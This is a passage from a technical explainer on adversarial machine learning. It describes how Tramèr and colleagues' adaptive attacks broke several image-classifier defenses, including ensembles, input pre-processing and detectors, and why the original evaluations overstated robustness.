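In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein introduced another remedy for badly scaled logits as part of their AutoAttack suite. Their loss uses ratios of logit differences, so rescaling the logits doesn't change it. But it does poorly on k-Winners-Take-All, where the problem is jumps in the activation function, and the full suite left that defense with 19% accuracy.

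### Had the original paper already tried this attack?

Pang and colleagues devote a section of the Max-Mahalanobis paper to adaptive attacks. They describe two, one that moves the features away from the true center and one that moves them toward a chosen wrong center, and report accuracies of 24.8% and 26.6%. Tramèr and colleagues write that the paper contains no analysis of adaptive attacks, which is wrong, at least as a description of the text.

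The first attack has an obvious flaw: features can move away from A without getting closer to any other center, as the second row of the table shows, so a higher loss need not mean a stronger attack. But the second attack has the same objective as the one that later broke the defense, apart from a factor of ½. Trying all nine wrong classes instead of one accounts for some, but perhaps not all, of the difference between 26.6% and 0.5%.

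The instructions for the authors' software, *Max Mahalanobis Training*, may explain the rest. They tell users to perform an adaptive attack by turning off an option called "normalize_output_for_ball". The name suggests that turning it off gives the attack raw distances instead of probabilities. If the attack still used cross-entropy, it differed from the attack described in the paper and would have encountered the same extreme logits.

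Pang and colleagues had also checked for masked gradients. Running PGD for 100 or 200 steps gave the same accuracy as 50, so the attack had converged, but convergence is weak evidence of robustness if the loss is poor. They also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from random queries. Accuracy under untargeted SPSA fell from 57% to 41% and then 37% as they increased the number of queries per step from 128 to 4,096 and then 8,192. They interpreted this as convergence toward the PGD result, and therefore as evidence of real robustness, but accuracy was still falling at the largest setting.

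They also claimed that the new loss outperformed cross-entropy when both were combined with adversarial training. At ε = 8/255, they reported accuracy of 53.5% compared with 47.8% for cross-entropy under one training attack, and 55.0% compared with 53.9% under another. Tramèr and colleagues did not test this claim and report results only for the model without adversarial training.

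## Why did three ensembles of models fail?

Three of the other defenses combine the answers of several networks, in the hope that a change that fools one network won't fool the rest if they differ enough. To make the networks differ, Error-Correcting Codes gives them different tasks, Ensemble Diversity rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes, and EMPIR stores their numbers at different levels of precision.

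This reasoning applies to an attacker who fools one member and hopes that the example transfers to the others. But a white-box attacker has access to every member and can search for a single change that fools the combination. Tramèr and colleagues noted that most earlier ensemble defenses had failed, and they chose these three because they appeared to be the strongest of their kind.

### A codeword for each class

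Verma and Swami gave each class a codeword, a row of +1s and −1s, and trained networks to reproduce it instead of outputting the usual single score per class. The idea comes from coding theory, which designs messages that a receiver can still read after noise flips some of the bits. If every pair of codewords differs in many positions, an attacker has to flip several outputs at once to change the label.

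To find the label, the model squashes each raw output z into the range from −1 to 1 with the tanh function, written σ here, and compares the results with every codeword C_k:

p(k) = max(σ(z) · C_k, 0) / Σ_i max(σ(z) · C_i, 0)

The product σ(z) · C_k is large when the outputs and the codeword have the same signs. In an example with four classes, each class has a five-position codeword, and any two codewords differ in at least three positions. A photograph of a cat should give five values near −1. An attacker might turn the third output positive, so that the networks produce −0.8, −0.6, 0.8, −0.8 and −0.9, and then turn the first output positive as well.

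| Class | Codeword | Product, one output wrong | Product, two outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | − − − − − | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Dog | + + + − − | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Ship | − − + + + | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Truck | + + − + + | −3.9 | −2.3 |

With one wrong output the model still answers "cat", with a probability of 59%. With two it answers "dog".

The 2020 paper describes the rule as choosing the codeword farthest from the outputs, which must be a slip. Verma and Swami's rule chooses the codeword that has the largest inner product with the outputs, and this is always the nearest one because all codewords made of +1s and −1s have the same length.

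The reported accuracy of 57% matches the model with 32-position codewords. Any two codewords differ in 16 positions, so in principle the model can tolerate seven flipped outputs. However, it consists of four networks with eight outputs each, so a change that fools one network can flip several outputs at once.

Under PGD this model kept 57.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.0% for the adversarially trained model from Mądry's laboratory. The code alone added little accuracy. A single network with 16-position codewords kept 9.9%, compared with 7.0% for an ordinary network, while four networks sharing a code of that length kept 51.5%. The NeurIPS meta-review of Verma and Swami's paper called the results "very promising".

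### An impossible accuracy at ε = 0.5

Verma and Swami also plotted accuracy against the perturbation bound, and on MNIST it was still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. At that bound, an attacker can turn every image solid gray (the limit described in the 2019 guidelines), so no model can do much better than 10%.

Verma and Swami used this limit to explain why accuracy drops around 0.5. They called the curve's subsequent fall to nearly zero "crucial evidence" that the robustness was genuine and did not come from gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion. Under the 2019 guidelines, the curve should reach zero, but this one did so at too large a perturbation. At 0.5, replacing every image with a gray one would have fooled the model on about nine in ten, but PGD fooled it on only about six in ten.

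### Two logarithms too many

Tramèr and colleagues found the likely cause in the code. After computing the class probabilities, the program took their logarithm and passed the result to softmax, and the cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. The first logarithm and the softmax cancel out in exact arithmetic because the probabilities add up to 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic this chain of operations can destroy the gradient.

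Suppose the cat photograph gives a raw output of −12 in all five positions. The tanh of −12 is so close to −1 that the computer stores exactly −1, and there the slope of tanh, 1 − σ², is exactly 0. The formula above then gives:

| Step | Cat | Dog | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product with codeword | 5 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Probability | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithm | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| Softmax | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

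The final logarithm gives a loss of 0, which the attack has to raise. But the gradient combines a slope of zero with divisions by zero, so it is either zero or undefined. Programmers often add a tiny constant inside a logarithm to avoid infinities, but this does not restore the slope. The attacker could still make progress by using the raw outputs, before tanh is applied. Moving one of them from −12 to −10 is a step toward another label, but tanh turns both values into −1.

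Tramèr and colleagues removed the squashing function and the extra logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 20%. They then attacked each of the nine wrong classes separately, repeated each search from five random starting points, and counted a success at any of the 100 steps instead of checking only the last. These changes brought accuracy below 5%.

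Such additions usually gain only a few percentage points each, so they can't make up for a poor loss function. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) also found, on other defenses, that targeting each wrong class in turn measures robustness more accurately than an untargeted attack does.

Removing the tanh squashing function changes the model, because tanh prevents any single output from outweighing the others. The attack therefore followed the gradients of a modified version of the defense, so anyone using this method has to check the resulting images on the original.

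### Rewarding different second guesses

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, gave all the networks the same task and averaged their probabilities. Networks that disagree about the true class would lose accuracy, so the researchers rewarded disagreement only about the wrong ones. For each network, they drop the probability of the true class and scale the remaining probabilities to a vector of length 1. The diversity is

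ED = det(MᵀM)

where the columns of M are these vectors. This equals the squared volume that the vectors span, and for two networks it is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between them.

For example, suppose two networks both label a photograph "dog" with a probability of 70%. If both put the remaining 30% on "cat", the diversity is 0. If one puts it on "cat" and the other on "ship", the diversity is 1, the maximum. If one puts it on "cat" and the other splits it evenly between "cat" and "ship", the diversity is 0.5.

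Training minimizes

Σ_k L_CE(F_k, y) − α · H(F) − β · log(ED)

The first term is the cross-entropy of each network, and H(F) is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is higher when the ensemble spreads its probability over more classes. The entropy term is necessary because, as Pang and colleagues proved, the best solution without it puts all the probability on the true class, and then the diversity term has no effect. The strongest version used α = 2 and β = 0.5.

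On CIFAR-10, training an ensemble of three networks with the new terms slightly reduced its error rate on clean images, from 6.8% to 6.6%. Examples made for one member also fooled the others less often. However, the training rewards diversity only on the training images, not on altered versions of them. Since the defense changes only the training, Tramèr and colleagues expected standard attacks to work, and looked for reasons why the original attacks had failed.

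### Seven attacks, ten steps

Pang and colleagues tested their ensemble with seven attacks, but several are nearly the same. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) is PGD started from the original image instead of a random point nearby. The Momentum Iterative Method (MIM) is BIM with momentum, so each step also follows the gradients of earlier steps. All three try to maximize the same loss, and in these tests all three took ten steps of ε/10, so if one failed because it had too few steps, the others probably would too.

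Another of the seven, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), takes just one large step and should always do worse than the iterative attacks. A fifth attack, EAD, is a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Both ran for 1,000 steps, which Tramèr and colleagues considered rather few for methods that also search for a constant.

Ten steps of ε/10 cover a distance of exactly ε. Starting from the original image, a pixel value reaches the edge of its range only if the gradient keeps the same sign at every step. From a random starting point, the edge may be up to 2ε away, and about half of the values can't reach the edge they are moving toward. This may explain why Tramèr and colleagues found that BIM often did better than PGD, although a random start usually helps. At ε = 0.01, the ensemble kept 46.6% accuracy under BIM and 48.4% under PGD.

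They also found it suspicious that the ensemble appeared more robust than an adversarially trained model, with 30.4% accuracy compared with 27.8% at ε = 0.02. In Pang and colleagues' tables, however, the first figure comes from PGD and the second from BIM. The adversarially trained model did better than the ensemble under PGD, with 32.8%, but worse under BIM, MIM and FGSM, so there was still reason for suspicion. The adversarially trained model was also quite weak. Mądry and colleagues had reported 45.8% at the larger bound of 0.031, though with a bigger network.

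Tramèr and colleagues started from the original evaluation code and the released weights, and changed the attack one step at a time at ε = 0.01:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD as in the original paper, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel-Bethge attack added | 5% |
| Brendel-Bethge attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

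Changing only the step size cut the reported accuracy by almost half. Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference, so each run had converged by then. New random starts still helped because the runs ended at different points, but PGD kept failing on some images.

### Walking along the boundary

For those images they used a different kind of attack, the Brendel-Bethge attack. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) introduced it by combining the older Boundary Attack with gradients. Like the Boundary Attack, it starts from a misclassified image and moves toward the clean one. A binary search between the two finds a point on the boundary where the label changes, and the attack then follows that boundary to get closer to the clean image.

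At each step it solves a small optimization problem:

minimize ‖x − x̃ − δ‖ subject to b · δ = c and ‖δ‖² ≤ r

Here x is the clean image, x̃ is the current point and δ is the next step. The vector b is the gradient of the gap between the log-probabilities of the true class and the most likely other class, and c is chosen so that the step lands back on the boundary. This treats the boundary as flat, so r keeps the step short enough for that to be roughly true. The attack also keeps every pixel value valid.

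The attack stays on the boundary because gradients are most likely to be reliable there. In tests by Brendel and colleagues, it reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained MNIST model to 49.1%, while PGD reduced it only to 60.1%. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the two attacks reduced accuracy almost equally, to 57.0% and 57.1%.

Against Ensemble Diversity, Tramèr and colleagues started the attack from examples that PGD had found at ε = 0.15, fifteen times the permitted bound. Twenty steps along the decision boundary brought enough of these examples within the bound to reduce accuracy to 5%. Pang and colleagues could not have used this attack, which appeared six months after their paper. But they could have reduced accuracy to 7% by running PGD with more and larger steps and a few restarts.

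### Three precisions and a vote

*EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) builds on earlier evidence that networks with coarsely rounded numbers resist attacks better but classify clean images less accurately. A 2-bit activation, for example, can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so rounding may remove a small change. The defense combines one ordinary 32-bit network with two coarse ones and takes a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, one coarse network used 2-bit activations and 4-bit weights, and the other used 2 bits for both. The ensemble needed less than 25% more computation and storage than the ordinary network.

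Sen and colleagues emphasized their ensemble's average accuracy over four attacks, which was 26.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 11.6% for a single ordinary network. An attacker would use only the strongest attack, so the average is a poor measure of robustness. Under PGD with 40 steps at ε = 0.1, the ensemble's accuracy was 13.55% and the single network's was 10.69%, while guessing would give 10%.

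A majority vote has no useful gradient, so Sen and colleagues attacked their ensemble using the average gradient of the networks that had voted for the winning class. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the probabilities of all three networks and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy of that average. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at ε = 0.031. It can't be higher at the original bound of 0.1, which allows all the same changes and more.

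This loss was not consistent, because it depends on the average probability and not on the votes. Suppose only two classes are plausible and the networks give the true one probabilities of 45%, 45% and 90%. Two networks vote for the wrong class, so the attack succeeds, but the average is 60% and the loss is only 0.51. If the probabilities are 60%, 60% and 1%, the average falls to about 40% and the loss rises to 0.91, although the majority is now correct.

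The conflict disappears once the loss is high enough. If the three networks' average probability for the true class is below 1/30, each network gives that class less than 1/10, and with ten classes it must then give some other class a higher probability. PGD could evidently push most images far enough, perhaps because networks trained on the same photographs share many weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues knew that the loss broke one of their rules, but it worked, so they didn't need a better loss.

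### Ensembles after 2020

Researchers later looked for better forms of diversity. GAL makes the members' gradients less similar, and DVERGE trains each member on adversarial examples made for the others. In 2022, Yu, Gao and Xu showed in *MORA* that standard attacks greatly overestimate the robustness of such ensembles, partly because the members' gradients can cancel out when added together. Their attack adjusts the weight of each member according to how easy it is to fool. It reduced most of the ensemble defenses they tested to zero or near-zero accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02. They also found that an ensemble that adds up logits can be wrong even when most of its members are right.

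*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that the usual adaptive version of PGD does not accurately measure the robustness of ensembles that choose among their members at random. It introduced an attack that goes through the members one by one and keeps a new change to the input only if it does not raise the average accuracy. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), a randomized ensemble withstood PGD without EOT, but AutoAttack was effective against it.

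The trick that broke EMPIR also worked on a 2024 defense, Ensemble Everything Everywhere. This defense gives one network the image at several noisy resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers, using a special rule instead of a plain average. AutoAttack left it with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first ran PGD with 500 steps, which left 54.0%. They then attacked a copy that used a plain average and transferred the results to the real model, which left 32.6%. Adding EOT lowered this to 27.5%, and more steps, more averaging and a margin loss lowered it to 11.3%.

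The first version of that evaluation had a bug that let the changes exceed the permitted bound. Stanislav Fort, who had co-written the defense paper, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues corrected the results and recommended saving the finished adversarial examples and checking them with a separate program.

Ensembles have done better when combined with adversarial training. *CARE* (2024), a study of security applications, found that an adaptive attack easily defeats a simple ensemble, while an adversarially trained one can resist several attacks. The gain from the ensemble itself may be small. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) averaged a network's weights during adversarial training, which approximates an ensemble with a single model. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.41 percentage points, or by 0.73 points with additional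 training data.

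## Why did compressing, mixing or masking the input fail?

Three more defenses alter each image before the network classifies it. Robust Sparse Fourier Transform compresses the image, Mixup Inference blends it with other images, and ME-Net discards pixels at random and fills in the gaps. This is meant to disrupt the attacker's carefully tuned change while leaving the picture recognizable. Mixup Inference and ME-Net also make random choices, so the attacker can't know exactly what input the network will receive.

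### Forty coefficients per digit

In *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018) defended against ℓ0 attacks, in which the attacker may change only a few pixels but can set them to any value. Their method uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. In most natural images, a few patterns with large coefficients carry nearly all the information, a property that JPEG compression also relies on. On MNIST, they kept the 40 largest of 784 coefficients. They also trained the network on digits compressed this way, which reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

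Compression alone doesn't remove an attack, because a single very bright pixel affects every coefficient. The defense therefore goes back and forth between two estimates, one of the k largest coefficients x̂ and one of the attacker's changes e to at most t pixels:

x̂ ← the k largest entries of F(y − e)

e ← the t largest entries of y − F⁻¹x̂

Here y is the image received and F is the transform. For example, suppose an attacker changes one pixel to 1 in a row of four pixels that all have the value 0.2. Let k and t both be 1, with the two updates made in turn. The largest coefficient belongs to the flat pattern, so the first compression sets every pixel to the average, 0.4. The altered pixel differs most from this, by 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 from the altered pixel and compressing again gives 0.25 everywhere. The next two rounds give 0.21 and then 0.20, the original value.

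Bafna and colleagues proved that the procedure recovers nearly the right coefficients against any attacker who changes at most cn/k pixels, where n is the number of pixels, k is the number of coefficients and c is a small constant. With 784 pixels and 40 coefficients, the proof doesn't cover even one changed pixel. The procedure may well work beyond that limit, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

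### Repairing the wrong examples

Bafna and colleagues used existing attacks to produce adversarial examples for the network without the correction step, then corrected these images and classified them again. One attack, which picks pixels by their influence on the output, reduced accuracy on MNIST to 31.1% by changing 55 pixels, and the correction raised it to 77.7%. The ℓ0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 0%, and the correction raised it to 72.8%.

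These tests are oblivious, like the first test of the blur defense in 2017, and they prove little for the same reason. Carlini-Wagner examples lie just on the wrong side of the boundary between two classes, so almost any further processing may push them back. We can't tell from these tests whether other changes of the same size would survive the correction.

Bafna and colleagues had written that an attacker might reverse-engineer the correction, but they did not see how, since they believed it was non-differentiable. They suggested starting the procedure from random values as protection, but left this out of their experiments because existing attacks were not designed against their defense.

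Tramèr and colleagues only had to rewrite the correction in a software library that computes gradients automatically to get usable gradients from it. The correction keeps the k largest values, as k-Winners-Take-All does, and this selection can also jump, but here the jumps did not stop gradient descent. They then ran the ℓ0 Carlini-Wagner attack on the correction and the network together. This attack finds a change that works, resets the pixels that contribute least and freezes them, then tries again with the rest.

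The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels. Carlini and Wagner had reported 15 for an undefended network, so the defense had no measurable effect. A stronger attack that targeted each wrong class in turn would have found smaller changes, but would have taken ten times as long.

The claim of over 75% accuracy at 55 pixels was already doubtful, because earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels can change which digit people see in an MNIST image. If the attacker has turned one digit into another, a model that still gives the original label is wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives an example for the ℓ∞ norm. On 100 MNIST images altered by up to 0.4 per pixel, a model with a mathematical guarantee of robustness gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with human labels only 63% of the time.

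### Blending the input with other images

Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of images and blends their labels in the same proportion. A network trained this way should respond roughly linearly as one image fades into another. Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, used this property when classifying images. They blend the input x with K randomly chosen images s_k and average the predictions:

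x̃_k = λx + (1 − λ)s_k

F_MI(x) = (1/K) · Σ F(x̃_k)

In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, λ is 0.6 and K is 15 (the original paper lists 30). The random images come from classes other than the one the network first predicts for x. If the network were perfectly linear, a clean photograph of a cat would get a score of 0.6 for "cat". The remaining 0.4 would be spread over nine other classes, about 0.04 each, so "cat" would still have by far the highest score.

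Pang and colleagues gave two reasons why blending the input with other images should stop attacks. Blending shrinks the attacker's change by the factor λ, from 8/255 to 4.8/255. It also moves the change onto a different image each time, and they thought adversarial changes work only near the image they were made for. However, blending shrinks the original image's pixel values by the same factor, so the change is as large as before relative to that image. The defense also reduced accuracy on clean images from 89.7% to 84.2%.

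The strongest version started from a network that a combination of mixup and adversarial training had already made somewhat robust. The table shows the original paper's results for this network on adversarial examples generated without accounting for the added defense, using 200 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255.

| Added at classification | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the oblivious attack |
|---|---|---|
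| Nothing | 89.7% | 42.5% |
| Random noise | 84.7% | 53.5% |
| Random rotation | 83.4% | 55.9% |
| Mixup Inference | 84.2% | 63.3% |

Just adding noise seems to make the network 11 percentage points more robust. Mixup Inference scored highest in the same test, but two older defenses based on random cropping and resizing, which Athalye and colleagues had already broken in 2018, came close with 57.9% and 60.3%.

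### Averaging finished attacks

Pang and colleagues also reported an adaptive attack, which left roughly 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious because a well-adapted attack should normally reduce accuracy much further than an oblivious one, which they say left 63.4%.

The original paper describes the adaptive attack in two incompatible ways. In the appendix, the attack averages the gradient over many blends at every step, while in the main text it runs to completion against different blends and then averages the resulting changes to the input. The code showed that Pang and colleagues had used the second method.

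Averaging the gradients makes a much stronger attack than averaging the finished changes. Suppose 15 separate attacks each push a pixel value to the edge of its permitted range, nine up by 8/255 and six down by 8/255. The average change is only 1.6/255 upward, a fifth of what the attack is allowed. If the attacker averages the gradients instead, and they are similar in size, the average points upward. PGD uses only the sign of this average, so it moves the pixel up by a full step and can continue to 8/255. Each later gradient also reflects the changes already made to the other pixels, and averaging the finished changes loses this coordination.

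Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through the whole defense, including the blending, and drew new random images at each of 50 steps. Since the defense averages the predictions for 15 blends, its gradient is already an average over them, and the attack needed no further EOT. Accuracy fell to 43.9%. Without Mixup Inference, the original network had 42.5% accuracy after 200 steps and 43.5% after 50, so nearly all the remaining robustness came from the network's adversarial training. More steps or restarts would probably have lowered the 43.9% a little, but Tramèr and colleagues didn't try them because the blending meant the attack required a lot of computation.

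### Dropping pixels and filling them in

*ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) sets randomly chosen pixels to zero and then reconstructs the image from the rest. Dropping the pixels should break up the attacker's pattern, and the reconstruction should restore the broad structure that people use to recognize objects.

The reconstruction treats the image as a table of numbers, or matrix, with a simple structure. In the simplest case, a matrix of rank 1, every row is a multiple of every other row. If one row is 2, 4 and another is 3 followed by a missing value, the missing value must be 6. Real images are more complicated, but Yang and colleagues found that the sum of fewer than five rank-1 matrices captures 90% of the energy in most CIFAR-10 images. They tried several reconstruction methods. The one that needs the least computation, universal singular value thresholding (USVT), breaks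 the masked image into rank-1 matrices and discards the weak ones. Nuclear-norm minimization searches for the simplest matrix that approximately fits the surviving pixels.

The network trains on reconstructions from ten different masks for every image. At test time, the defense draws one new mask and classifies the resulting reconstruction. The most robust version on CIFAR-10 kept about half of the pixels.

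This defense was evaluated much more thoroughly than the other two. Since the reconstruction isn't differentiable, Yang and colleagues attacked it with BPDA, treating the whole pre-processing step as if it returned the image unchanged. After 1,000 steps at ε = 8/255, the network kept 40.8% accuracy without adversarial training and 52.8% with it. Adversarial training alone gave 45.0% on the same architecture. BPDA had reduced three earlier pre-processing defenses to 9% accuracy or less.

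They also designed two adaptive attacks. One finds a change that fools the network on the reconstructed image and applies it to the original. The other restricts the gradient to the image's main patterns. The adversarially trained model kept 62.5% and 74.7% accuracy under these attacks. Both were weaker than the BPDA attack they were based on, so the evaluation effectively depended on BPDA alone. But that attack used only one random mask to compute the gradient at each step.

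### Forty masks per step

Tramèr and colleagues began with three ideas: averaging gradients over many masks, using BPDA for the reconstruction but not the masking, and replacing BPDA with an attack that estimates gradients from output scores. They don't describe testing the third idea. They worked mainly with two USVT models that the defense's authors supplied.

| Attack | Standard training | Adversarial training |
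|---|---|---|
| BPDA, one mask per step | 35% | 50% |
| BPDA, gradient averaged over 40 masks | 15% | 32% |

The results in the first row are consistent with the original ones. The attack in the second row adds EOT, and accuracy falls by about 20 percentage points for both models. The same attack reduced the accuracy of a model with nuclear-norm reconstruction to 13%. That method was not tested with adversarial training, which would have taken about ten years of processor time.

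The adversarially trained ME-Net is less robust (32% accuracy under attack) than the same network with adversarial training alone (over 40%). This is probably because the attack used in training, which applied one mask per step, was too weak, as it was for k-Winners-Take-All.

They then tried to find out why the standard model still kept 15% accuracy. BPDA assumes that pre-processing returns nearly the original image, but USVT hardly reconstructed anything, and its output looked much like the masked image. They therefore computed gradients through the actual mask and used BPDA only for USVT. This attack did slightly worse, possibly because the cruder approximation is accurate on average. If every pixel survives with the same probability, averaging over many masks weakens the effect of all pixels equally, so the sign of the gradient stays the same.

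While looking for bugs in their own code, the attackers removed the pre-processing and attacked the bare network. They expected it to have no robustness because it had not been trained on adversarial examples, but they could not get its accuracy below 10%. Yang and colleagues had measured 0% for an ordinary network. The bare network's gradients also highlighted recognizable features of the image, as they do in adversarially trained models.

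This suggests that most of ME-Net's remaining robustness comes from training on masked images, and that masking at test time adds perhaps five percentage points. Yang and colleagues had intended the masks partly to provide extra training examples, and Tramèr and colleagues thought the result supported the idea that such training can make representations somewhat more robust. The effect is small compared with that of adversarial training, and a better attack might still remove it.

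### Why restarts can't replace averaging

Yang and colleagues knew that randomness might hinder the attack, and tried up to 50 random restarts. Going from 10 to 50 restarts lowered the accuracy of their adversarially trained model from 48.7% to 44.8%. Averaging over 40 masks lowered accuracy much more, with roughly the same amount of computation.

Imagine an attack that takes one step on a CIFAR-10 image. Each of the 3,072 values should move in a certain direction, and all matter equally. The gradient for a single mask is so noisy that it has the right sign for only 60% of the values. Moving 60% of them the right way and 40% the wrong way gives a net progress of 20% of the possible maximum. If the noise follows a bell curve and is independent for each value, the alternatives compare as follows:

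| Attack | Gradients computed | Values moved the right way | Net progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mask | 1 | 60% | 20% |
| Best of 50 restarts, one mask each | 50 | 62% | 24% |
| Average over 40 masks | 40 | 94.5% | 89% |

Restarts help when some starting points are much better than others. Here every run has the same proportion of mistakes, only in different places, and with thousands of values, no run does much better than the rest by chance. Averaging cancels the noise before the attacker chooses a direction.

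Taking more steps helps, but not enough. Suppose the attack moves each value by 2/255 per step and keeps it within 8/255 of the original. With one mask per step, a value often moves back, and in the long run it is on average only 56% of the way to the correct edge of its range, compared with 98% when the attack uses 40 masks per step.

Randomness also undermines attacks that don't use gradients. When the label depends on a random mask, as it does in ME-Net, the Boundary Attack may keep a bad step because of one unlucky draw. ME-Net's 87.4% accuracy against that attack was therefore weak evidence of robustness.

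### Is the randomness worth having?

The combination of BPDA and EOT soon became a standard test for defenses of this kind. Three months after the 2020 study appeared, *Stochastic Security* (2020) called the combination the strongest known attack on pre-processing defenses and used it as the main test of a new defense.

The number of samples also matters. In the evaluation of another randomized defense, *DRIFT* (2025), raising the number of samples per step from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points at bounds from 4/255 to 8/255. Going from 10 samples to 20 still lowered accuracy by 6.3 points at 8/255, so a figure based on 20 samples may be well above the true robustness. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reduced the noise in the gradient estimates. Its attack left almost no robustness in even a carefully tuned defense that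 applies random image transformations.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that most such defenses have too little randomness to withstand even ordinary PGD.

Random defenses, unlike fixed ones, also give an attacker a new chance of success each time they submit the same image. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that ME-Net sometimes misclassified an image only because it drew a bad mask. If a model classifies an image correctly 95% of the time, it has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95^20). In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, including Tramèr and Carlini, recommended avoiding randomness in defenses against white-box attacks where possible.

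Lucas and colleagues tested how much randomness contributed to the robustness of three defenses by comparing each with a version that reused the same random numbers every time. Two were about equally robust either way. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Its accuracy under a version of PGD was 88% with new noise each time, but only 67% when the noise was always the same. They concluded that most of DiffPure's robustness came from removing the noise.

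The missing 21 points could mean that the randomness really helps, or that it makes the attack fail. Another of their results favors the second explanation, because accuracy was already back at 88% when the defense cycled through just three fixed noise patterns. A white-box attacker who knows all three patterns has very little to guess, and an attack that averaged over them at every step would probably have done better.

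## How were three defenses that reject suspicious inputs evaded?

The eight defenses described so far classify every input. The other five can reject an input, so an attacker has to find one small change that both fools the classifier and gets past a detector. Three of the five, all except Asymmetrical Adversarial Training and Temporal Dependency, reject images that lack some property their designers expected ordinary images to have.

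A detector's detection rate is the share of adversarial examples it rejects, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean images it rejects. The two rates need to be read together, because a detector that rejects one image in five at random scores 20% on both. If the detection rate falls below the false-positive rate, the detector is more likely to accept an adversarial example than a clean image.

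### Adding noise to test the logits

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) started from the observation that a little random noise barely changes the logits of an ordinary image, but tends to raise the true class's logit relative to the wrong one's on an adversarial example. The researchers pictured each adversarial example as lying in a narrow cone surrounded by the true class, so that a random step usually leads back toward that class.

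Their detector adds noise to the image many times and measures how much ground the predicted class y loses to each other class i:

Δ_i(x) = average over δ of [ (z(x+δ)_i − z(x+δ)_y) − (z(x)_i − z(x)_y) ]

The defense rejects the image if this value exceeds a threshold for any class i. Each pair of classes has its own threshold, set to keep the false-positive rate at about 1%. The class that gains the most is also a good guess at the original label, so the defense can try to correct the label as well as reject the image.

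Against ordinary PGD at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the detector rejected 99.1% of the adversarial examples and only 0.2% of the clean images. Roth and colleagues then considered an attacker who knows about the noise and uses EOT, averaging the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies at every step. The detection rate fell to 71.4%, at a false-positive rate of 4.5%. They also tried computing gradients through the test itself, but averaging over noise worked best. They concluded that even an attacker who knew about the defense could not evade it.

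### Two ways to fail the same test

To see what an attack would have to do, Tramèr and colleagues split the statistic into two terms:

s₁ = average over δ of [ z(x+δ)_i − z(x+δ)_y ]

s₂ = z(x)_y − z(x)_i

The first term is the negative of the predicted class's average lead over class i with noise, and it grows as the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise. The second term is the same lead without noise, so it measures confidence. Their sum is how much the noise reduces the lead on average. The numbers below are invented, with a threshold of 2.

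| Input | Lead without noise (s₂) | Average lead with noise | s₁ | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 8 | 7 | −7 | 1 | Accepted |
| PGD example | 30 | 20 | −20 | 10 | Rejected |
| PGD example made with EOT | 30 | 25 | −25 | 5 | Rejected |
| Carlini-Wagner example | 0.1 | −5 | 5 | 5.1 | Rejected |
| Example that imitates a photograph | 8 | 6.5 | −6.5 | 1.5 | Accepted |

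PGD keeps raising the loss after the model is already wrong, so the wrong class ends up with an unnaturally large lead over the true class, and a large lead can shrink more under noise. Carlini-Wagner examples lie just across the decision boundary, where the lead is so small that slight noise is enough to restore the true class. EOT makes PGD examples hold up better under noise, but the attack still makes the lead as large as it can.

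Both patterns result from what these particular attacks optimize. An image can be misclassified without being extremely confident or extremely close to the boundary, as in the last row of the table. The detector had learned to recognize two familiar attacks, and its designers mistook the traits of those attacks for traits of all adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues call this a common misconception, and it also appears in the other two defenses.

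### Copying the logits of a real image

Their attack asks for moderate confidence directly. It picks an ordinary image x_t from another class and uses PGD to minimize

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

This attack is a feature adversary, a type of attack Sara Sabour and three colleagues proposed in 2015, aimed at the network's last layer. If the layer's outputs closely match those for a real image of the wrong class, that class has the same lead over every other class as it has on the real image.

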